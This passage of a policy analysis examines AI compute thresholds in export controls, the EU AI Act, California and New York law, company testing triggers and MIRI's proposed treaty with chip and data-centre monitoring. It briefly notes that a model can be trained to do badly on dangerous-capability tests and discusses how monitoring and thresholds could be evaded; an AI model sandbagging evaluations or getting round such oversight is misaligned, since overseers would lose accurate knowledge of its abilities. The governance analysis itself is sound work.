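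The law and other governments caused part of the delay. Congress had written MTOPS into the statute, and in 2002 Commerce argued that only a change in the law could replace it. The United States raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS that January, but the other Wassenaar members stayed at 28,000 until December, according to the Commerce Department page *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*. For AI chips, the Bureau took twelve months to close the gap that allowed the H800, and about eighteen more to require a licence for the H20. The Bureau moved faster by acting alone, but Nvidia still had enough time in a year to design and sell a new product.

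These histories can't show how much the limits achieved overall, because nobody can observe what China or Russia would have done without them. Even in 1998 the government had little information about how other countries used powerful computers, and military programmes are secret. DeepSeek published unusual detail about one training run, but that doesn't show how many other Chinese projects chip shortages delayed or prevented. People also tend to study the limits that failed in interesting ways.

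Some failures of export limits came from poor enforcement, and even a perfect formula for measuring computer performance would not have prevented them. Such failures can be mistaken for flaws in the formula. For example, GAO reported in 1998 that exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which an IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million. By January 2002, more than 700 checks on American computers in China were overdue, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

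A government can change a limit that is not obsolete. When President Trump agreed to the sale of the H200 to China, the chip scored more than three times the 2023 limit, so it still counted as a powerful chip under the formula. What had changed was the government's position on selling such chips to China, a matter of trade and foreign policy that no technical measure could have settled.

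## Compute thresholds in law and company policy, and their alternatives

AI safety laws set compute thresholds for whole training runs, rather than for individual chips as export rules do. This avoids the problem that clusters caused for export controls, because a developer can't get under the threshold by spreading a run over more or slower chips. But the threshold is still based on the compute used to train a model, and lawmakers care about what the model can do.

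### What the laws count

The US order of 2023 is no longer in force, but its figure of 10²⁶ operations reappears in two state laws.

| Law | Figure (operations) | Compute that counts | Other criteria | Who may change the figure | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Everything spent on improving the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | The Commission can designate a model below the figure | The Commission | None in the text of July 2026 |
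| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, not defined further | None for models | The Secretary of Commerce | None before President Trump revoked it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | Heavier duties for companies with yearly revenue over $500 million | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by January 2027 |
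| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Broadly as in California | Revenue over $500 million | The legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under SB 53, any developer over the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. A developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that instead covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

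Laws differ on what counts as training because engineers also disagree about it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, and the industry has no standard for measuring or reporting compute. European lawmakers chose a broader definition that includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

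Counting the compute used to generate training data does less to catch distillation than it seems to. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with 10 billion. Generating the text takes about 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the student on it takes another 6 × 10²². The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The student would exceed that threshold only if officials also counted the compute used to train the teacher.

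Companies that modify someone else's model raise a similar problem. According to Pinsent Masons, under the approach the EU's AI Office outlined in 2025, a company takes on the duties for a systemic-risk model if its changes use more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The AI Office assumed that nobody had yet made a modification that large. A company could download an open model and greatly improve its reasoning with a small fraction of that compute, without taking on the duties.

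Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, expand a smaller one, or use more inference to make up for less training. California's definition makes fine-tuning harder to use this way because it adds the compute for later changes to the original run's total. None of the laws in the table addresses the use of more inference to make up for less training.

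### Revising the European figure

Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without proposing a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, so a revision could in principle take effect within months.

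In practice the Commission has taken longer to decide. MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission would brief member states in September on a plan to update the threshold. In February 2026 an internal note listed the review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one.

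The July 2026 amendments did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, which remains in the consolidated text of Article 51. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. According to Mondaq, it did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

Bertuzzi calls the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10²³ by April 2026, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But most of the pressure has been to raise it. MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to spare local firms. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, proposed 10²⁶ on the grounds that 10²⁵ would cover less capable models than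 lawmakers had intended.

Both complaints can be right, because they apply to thresholds with different purposes. The compute used for the largest models rises each year, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise too. The compute needed for any given capability falls, so a threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon has to fall. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that systemic risks are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, which favours the first purpose. Article 51 does not specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the figure as the technology improves.

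If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to rely more on its power to designate individual models. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the act lists criteria other than compute for it to consider. The February note included work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside for the year, so the Commission gave the threshold priority over the criteria it would need when the threshold failed.

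The AI Office now has better ways to learn about models below the compute threshold. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the rest went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. These powers could uncover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but only if officials already have a reason to ask about it.

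American rules show a trade-off between how quickly a threshold can be updated and how long it lasts. The 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce update its threshold whenever necessary, but the next president revoked the whole order before the department had finished its reporting rule. California's threshold is harder to remove or revise because only the legislature can change it. Congress had earlier made the export control metric hard to revise in the same way, by writing MTOPS into the statute.

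The journal article suggests a compromise in which a legislature lets an agency change the threshold immediately and take public comments afterwards. It also favours a fixed timetable for reviews. In a survey it cites, US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, and all of them said such reviews had improved rules at least some of the time.

### Testing triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI

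Company policies once used compute to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. In 2024 the company kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the interval from three months to six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as the data since 2020 suggest, a fourfold trigger would require tests about every seven months and a twofold trigger about every three and a half.

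These triggers accounted for better algorithms, which a legal threshold in plain FLOP does not. A company can estimate effective compute from its own scaling curves, but a new architecture could make that estimate wrong. Suppose that small experiments show a twofold gain and the company trains its next model with the same compute as the last. Under a fourfold trigger, it would not see a need to test the model. If the gain grew with scale and reached twentyfold in the full run, the company would have missed a large jump. Anthropic's calendar rule would still have required a test within months, whatever the architecture.

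OpenAI dropped the compute trigger when it revised its framework in April 2025. The revised version covers new frontier models before release, agents that advance the frontier, and changes in how the company offers a model if these could greatly increase its capability. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite centres on published risk reports. These approaches suit models like GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. They also leave more to the company's judgement. An outsider could in principle check whether compute had quadrupled, but would find it hard to dispute a company's view that an update was not significant enough to test.

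### The case for a first filter and the case against

Heim and Koessler argue that officials should use legal compute thresholds only to decide which models to examine, and then use the results of the examination to decide what a developer must do. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would only have to do some paperwork and testing before officials could leave it alone. Compute is also easier for outsiders to check than most measures, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour.

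Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her position, the relation between training compute and risk changes over time, and more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also leave out inference.

One of her examples compares two open models: Falcon 180B, released by a research institute in Abu Dhabi in 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. Llama outperformed Falcon with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in training compute was smaller because Meta used far more text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (3.5 trillion tokens) and Llama about 7 × 10²³ (15 trillion tokens), or about a fifth as much. Both were below the European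 threshold, so the example does not show that the threshold failed to cover a dangerous model.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, and Hooker allows for thresholds that change with the models released each year. They disagree about whether a crude and shifting proxy is still worth using. The answer depends on whether officials use the threshold to select models for examination or to exempt them from it. A model above the threshold deserves a closer look because it is probably among the most capable of its time and may have abilities that nobody has seen before. The threshold is much less useful for deciding that a model below it needs no examination, and Hooker's objections apply mainly to that use. Every law with a threshold uses it in both ways, because a regulator with limited staff has to ignore most models.

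### Errors on both sides of the line

The best-documented cases of risky models below the compute thresholds are specialised models. Researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as toxic. Finding a molecule is only one step towards a weapon, but the example shows that a general threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP is irrelevant to some tools of this kind.

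The US order tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, but the journal article points out that officials would have trouble checking what a developer had trained on. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by mixing in slightly more ordinary text than biological data. This would have roughly doubled the training compute but left the model subject only to the general threshold of 10²⁶.

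General-purpose models can fall below the threshold because developers improve them after pre-training. The article suggests setting the threshold low enough to leave a buffer for these gains, which it estimates can equal those from up to 30 times as much training compute. If officials thought models became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, a thirtyfold buffer would lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 would then be right at the threshold, as would a growing number of models that nobody considers dangerous.

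Such a low threshold is politically difficult. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the cutoff was about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals. By his figures, models just above the cutoff are no longer the leaders, but they could still be unsafe.

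Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a fixed compute threshold every year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the same run will cost about $1.9 million after five years and about $500,000 after ten, which many university departments could pay. According to the journal article, only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but over 200 did by the time it was written. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

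The two kinds of error also affect different people. A small company with a harmless model knows what the rules cost it and can complain to its government, while the people whom a missed model might harm don't know they are at risk. This probably helps explain why governments have pressed the Commission to raise its threshold, even though falling compute requirements are an equally good reason to lower it. MLex reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The act already lets a developer argue, in exceptional cases, that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. An easier procedure would reduce the burden of false alarms without exempting a whole class of models.

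### Alternatives to a fixed figure

An ideal measure would let a developer determine before training whether a model was in scope. It would be hard to game and would still work after architectures changed.

| Measure | Known before training? | Hard to game? | Robust to a new architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, though distillation can get around it | No |
| Effective compute | Only for familiar methods | No: the developer supplies the efficiency figure | Only after large-scale tests |
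| Share of the largest run's compute | If the leaders disclose theirs | Mostly | No: an efficient outsider stays below it |
| Training plus inference compute | No: users decide how long to run a model | No, for models anyone can download | Partly |
| Capability tests | No | Partly: a developer can aim for a score | Yes, if the tests cover the right dangers |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Partly | For large companies only |

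Officials who used effective compute to keep thresholds up to date would have to get the efficiency estimate from the developer, who has a reason to give a low one. DeepSeek could do this without lying, because published efficiency estimates for mixture of experts put DeepSeek-V3 on either side of the European threshold. Effective compute also doesn't account for defences. If society became better at stopping a particular misuse, officials might want to raise the threshold even if methods had become more efficient.

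A threshold set as a share of the largest training run would stay near the frontier without officials updating it. Hooker prefers something like this to a fixed number. It suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but it is worse than a fixed number at catching a danger that stays the same as the frontier advances. If the largest runs grow 4.1-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows about 12-fold a year. A capability that initially needs ten times the threshold would then fall below it in about 11 months, compared with 25 months under a fixed threshold.

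Legislators can serve both purposes by setting more than one compute threshold. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in the US in 2024, would have required developers of models trained with less compute to register and run standard tests, and developers of models trained with more to submit a safety plan and get a permit. The lower threshold could fall as dangerous capabilities came to require less compute, while the upper one rose as frontier models used more. If the lower tier required little more than a form and an automated test, covering several hundred models might be acceptable.

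Inference compute is hard to add to the total because nobody knows in advance how much a model will use. A regulator could convert inference into training compute with a rule of thumb like Ord's, but the conversion rate varies by task, and developers don't control how long people run downloaded models. Regulators would do better to treat inference as a separate activity with its own rules.

Ansari examines twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that major cloud or AI companies already sell the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None is adequate against a government that runs the models itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the hosting platform may survive. Ansari alone rated how ready each method is, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five. Checking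 customers is also harder at the inference stage. A company that rents a large cluster for months is easy to identify, but inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

Capability tests come closest to serving the laws' purpose, and a change of architecture does not make them obsolete. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen measures the same thing whatever the model's design. In practice, though, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, evaluators have no common standard, and a thorough test needs more access than many developers want to give. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the dangerous questions, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

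Tests also come after the developer has paid to train the model. The Commission is trying to reduce this drawback with forecasts. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal under which companies would estimate when their future models may exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The Commission might combine these estimates into an industry-wide picture that includes trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency. The forecasts would rely on some of the assumptions that tests are meant to avoid, but developers would still have to test the finished model even if a forecast were wrong.

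A revenue threshold is easy to check and doesn't depend on how a model works, so a large company stays covered when it adopts a new architecture. But the threshold can miss a small or new company with a very efficient method. DeepSeek put the cost of the chip time for V3 at under $6 million, far below the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill. A revenue threshold would also miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

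A spending threshold covers that kind of laboratory if it counts the whole research budget, including experiments. A threshold that counts only the cost of one training run goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce that cost. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required a model to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to be covered. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million already bought 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if FLOP per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, it would buy about 5 × 10²⁶ five years later. A model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would then cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill's scope, although the same amount would have been covered five years earlier.

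How a law combines its tests may matter more than which tests it uses. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that exceed both the compute figure and the revenue figure, so a developer that stays below either one avoids those duties. If a company with $50 billion in revenue built its best model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would not count as a frontier model. A law that applied to developers exceeding either figure would cover that company because of its revenue, and would also cover a company with less revenue that used enough compute. But it would cover many large companies whose models are all harmless, unless it limited the revenue test to companies that spend heavily on AI research.

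### Governing systems and companies

Goemans and colleagues argue that rules aimed at the model will cover less of the danger as more capability comes from what people do with a finished model. These "non-model gains" can come from longer inference, better tools, or access to resources the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise.

Google's Big Sleep shows how much tools can add. It combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code for its own operations. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can copy the method at almost no cost. The gains from specialised data are harder to measure because the data are secret, but Goemans and colleagues cite research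 in which such data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

One alternative is to keep testing models but change what the tests measure. Testers now try to find the limit of what a model can do, but that limit keeps moving as users find better methods. Goemans and colleagues note that developers are starting to ask instead what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Developers would also repeat the tests after release, when new methods appear on public leaderboards or code-sharing sites. Repeating them would help account for larger inference budgets, which a test at release can miss.

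They also consider rules that apply beyond the model itself. A company whose product, such as a coding agent, makes a model much more capable would take on some of a model developer's duties. Cloud companies might check their customers, look for signs of misuse, or watch for unusual amounts of inference. But officials would struggle to pick out the few important products among many harmless ones, and monitoring customers' work raises legal problems with privacy. Unusual amounts of inference also stop being a useful signal if ordinary customers start using just as much.

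Rules for how a company makes decisions are called entity governance. They might require channels for staff to report problems, a safety team with real authority, or an extra review before the company releases a model that can reason for much longer. A government could go further and require registration or a licence. These duties apply to the company's work as a whole, so they don't lapse when a new architecture lets it train a better model with a tenth of the compute.

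Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that company rules reach few of the people who use open models, that licences can protect established companies from competition, and that internal procedures can turn into form-filling. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover. The company would benefit from their caution about licences but not from their argument for more duties.

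One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models might be enough. Goemans and colleagues reply that the danger also depends on how many people can reach a given level of capability. As widely available models improve, more people can reach that level by combining them with good tools and long inference, even if the very best results still need a frontier model. This reply is persuasive for fixed dangers but less so for new ones, which will probably appear first in the largest companies' models, where rules on the model still provide most of the protection.

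Another objection is that the alternatives are unready or impossible, and that pursuing them all would divide scarce resources among a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues agree that some may never work, but think it would be riskier to wait until rules for models have clearly failed. The slow replacement of MTOPS supports starting early, but gives less support to developing every option at once. Company duties need no new technology and could start soon, while monitoring inference across cloud providers depends on methods that nobody has tried at that scale.

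Goemans and colleagues recommend covering the cases that all these rules miss with defences that don't depend on identifying the model. Their example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which US policy requires of suppliers that federally funded researchers use. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the model that helped was trained with 10²³ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

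## Plans that rely on monitoring large data centres

A government that agrees to stop training large models will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Most proposals for AI treaties set a limit on training compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and some would check compliance by tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written such a treaty in full. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. They think such AI could cause human extinction, and they expect that learning to build it safely could take decades.

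### What the treaty would require

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. People could keep running these models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one of them further.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show officials the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only methods on an official list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

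Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

| Part of the treaty | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody can train a dangerous model with less |
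| Approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller runs are harmless, and inspectors can recognise an unapproved method |
| Limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models | No existing model becomes dangerous with that much extra training |
| Chips gathered in declared sites | Training needs many closely linked chips, and officials can find them |
| Checks on how chips are used | Training looks different from inference |
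| Permission to keep running older models | Longer inference does not make them dangerous |
| Limits on research | Officials can identify the people able to discover better methods |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so they chose a low figure.

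The limit on further training may be the weakest of the three. Before reasoning techniques, 10²³ FLOP was a normal amount of post-training compute for a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, but the same amount can now improve a model much more.

The permission to run older models depends on a judgement from August 2025 that existing systems could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. That judgement predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of 2026. If it no longer holds, inspectors would have to check not only whether anyone is training new models but also what models do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

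The draft allows for some technical change. Its definition of training covers any method of adjusting a model's parameters, including methods nobody uses yet. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also let an international agency lower its limit as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accepts that new architectures would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. It proposes that experts revise the threshold when a model matches earlier models' performance with less compute.

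Lowering a threshold is easier than finding the machines it then covers. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, officials would have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. If it fell 60-fold a year, they would have about eight months. Scher and colleagues think officials could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Eventually the treaty would have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

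### How such a regime could fail

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the treaty, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates each by how hard it would be to reverse. The table gives the technical ones, with the three about dangerous models combined.

| Development | Reversing it, in Barnett's judgement | What governments would then need |
|---|---|---|
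| Distributed training improves | Difficult | A lower limit on the size or memory of unmonitored clusters |
| Training becomes more efficient | Almost impossible | Lower thresholds, and later smaller clusters |
| A new paradigm or longer inference produces dangerous capabilities | Almost impossible | Monitoring of inference, or a different approach altogether |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult | Responses to all three developments above |
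| Existing chips spread too widely | Difficult | A broad political effort to find and collect them |
| Chip production spreads to more factories | Difficult | Inspectors at many more sites |
| Chip monitoring proves unreliable | Reversible | Full access to what the chips are running, or a shutdown |
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Monitoring of inference, even on small clusters |

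A dangerous model is hard to delete because training leaves copies of its parameters on many chips. The parameters of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

The developments also make one another worse. A few thousand untracked chips may not matter while training a dangerous model takes far more, but they matter a great deal once training becomes efficient enough. Barnett adds that if AI systems learned to do AI research, limits on human researchers would achieve much less.

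These ratings are one expert's judgement. Barnett did not measure how close any of these developments is or estimate its probability. A change he rates as almost impossible to reverse can still be unlikely, and he calls one example, a far more efficient new paradigm, speculative. He also says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument is strong for keeping records of where chips are, which costs little and leaves other policies available, but weaker for a ban on training, which would be expensive if imposed too early.

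### Distributed training and the location of chips

Ansari reports that startups have used distributed training to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs of 2026 probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 1,700 times as much.

The gap to the treaty's limit is far smaller. A run of 6 × 10²² FLOP is large enough to need approval, and one about 17 times larger would reach the threshold for the ban. Distributed training could therefore undermine the treaty long before it caught up with the leading companies. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

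Distributed runs may also need more compute to reach the same performance. Runs of 10 billion parameters can't show how large this penalty would be for a frontier model, and Ansari cites a study that found it unclear whether the methods could keep up at that scale. Even so, a modest penalty would not protect the treaty for long. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the gains would offset a doubling of the compute required in under eight months.

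Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, because distributed training would let many data centres train a model together. Sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. Export officials had the same problem in the 1990s, when they rated computers individually and buyers linked them into clusters.

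Barnett says the vast majority of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but he gives no percentage. The danger depends on the number of chips outside the monitored sites, so even an exact percentage would not settle whether the treaty could work. Suppose the world had chips equal to 10 million H100s and 99% were in declared sites. The other 1% would equal 100,000 H100s, which together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours at the speed assumed above.

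Compute is concentrated today partly because large data centres are the most efficient way to train a large model when nobody forbids it. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that broke a treaty to behave differently, so current figures on concentration are a poor guide to where illegal training would happen.

### Would monitoring work on other chips?

Once chips are in a declared site, inspectors still have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Scher and colleagues would station people there at first, because they do not trust the security of today's chips. They expect it to take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to monitor remotely. If the security proved inadequate in the meantime, owners would have to switch their chips off.

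Ansari finds that the monitoring methods treaties need most are the least developed. One is a counter built into the chip that records how many operations the chip has performed and that the owner can't alter. Ansari cites estimates that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Data centres usually replace AI chips within a few years, so by the time a feature designed for a current chip became common, most chips of that design might be gone.

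Ansari rates how ready each method is, which does not show whether it would work on a different chip design. Many of the examples depend on particular features of Nvidia's H100, such as its debugging counters, the secret keys Nvidia fuses into it at the factory, and a protected area that can prove what software is running. Other companies' protected areas work differently, and AMD's is mainly on the central processor, not the AI chip. Even Nvidia's protected area, in the version Ansari describes, could not cover a task spread over several chips, which rules out any large training run.

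Another proposal is to put a separate security processor beside the AI chip to check everything that goes in and out. This design might be easier to transfer to a new chip, since engineers could reuse much of the processor. They would still have to program it to interpret the new chip's instructions.

Inspectors could instead limit the links between groups of chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more communication than inference, so slow links would let a group of chips run a model but not help train a large one efficiently. This would work with almost any chip design, but it depends on how developers train. As distributed training improves, slow links will become less effective at restricting training while still allowing inference.

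Software can also classify computing work by its power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari cites, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. This suggests that monitoring may work on new architectures, but the result applies only to cloud customers who are not trying to mislead anyone.

Inspectors must also know which chips to count. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips are recognisable by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but expect designs to change. Their treaty therefore sets its limit by a cluster's total speed and memory, whatever chips it contains. This should cover most new digital chips, but the speed formula counts multiplications and additions, so it might not give a clear figure for an analogue or optical chip that calculates in another way.

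Physical inspection is the monitoring method least affected by changes in architecture, because an inspector can visit a building and count machines of any design. But inspectors can't learn what the machines are doing by counting them.

### Can governments restrict research instead?

The treaty is also meant to prevent these changes. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on distributed training and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

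Scher and colleagues think that thresholds would not last without these restrictions. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. Another jump of that size would mean lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about two, perhaps with no warning.

If new methods always required enormous experiments, limits on chips would prevent most discoveries and governments could leave researchers alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether they do, using 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, it estimates the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. The table converts these speeds into equivalent numbers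 of H100s.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Processes tokens in parallel | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales a network's internal values | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the attention calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's parameters, and the values used to adjust them, among chips | Negligible | 51 |

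Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

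Of the five innovations in the table, only ZeRO needed more hardware than the treaty would allow outside monitored sites. The transformer is the most worrying example because it changed the compute requirements of the whole field. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 16-bit speed could repeat every experiment in the original transformer paper in about an hour and a half.

Counting innovations is a crude way to measure progress, though, because the transformer counts the same as RMSNorm, which gave a gain of only about 9% in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Barnett also counted only the compute used in the original experiments, and proving a method at scale may take much more. He had no data on failed attempts, on methods that closed companies kept secret, or on post-training, which helped GPT-5 overtake GPT-4.5. These omissions probably led him to underestimate the compute that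 discovery requires. On the other hand, researchers with less hardware would have run smaller experiments, so some of the 36 innovations may have needed less compute than their inventors used.

Newer innovations have also taken more compute. The amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a compute limit would matter much more. Some of the growth probably reflects the hardware researchers had rather than what they needed.

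The study supports MIRI's view that compute limits need research limits to back them up. It also shows that research limits would be hard to enforce. Inspectors watching data centres would not notice an experiment as small as the transformer's, so officials would have to watch people. The treaty provides for interviews, checks on where researchers work, auditors inside some organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

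That estimate applies best to current methods. If the next paradigm came from the study of the brain, as Byrnes expects, its inventors might not be on anyone's list of AI researchers. The treaty lets officials extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI and other approaches that seem likely to succeed, but officials would have to identify promising approaches before anyone had shown that they worked.

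All of this evidence comes from people at one organisation, MIRI. Barnett co-wrote both the treaty and the two papers that assess its weaknesses. His figures for the 36 innovations come from published papers, so others can check them, but nobody outside MIRI has yet rated the fifteen ways to fail in the same way.

### The costs of restricting research

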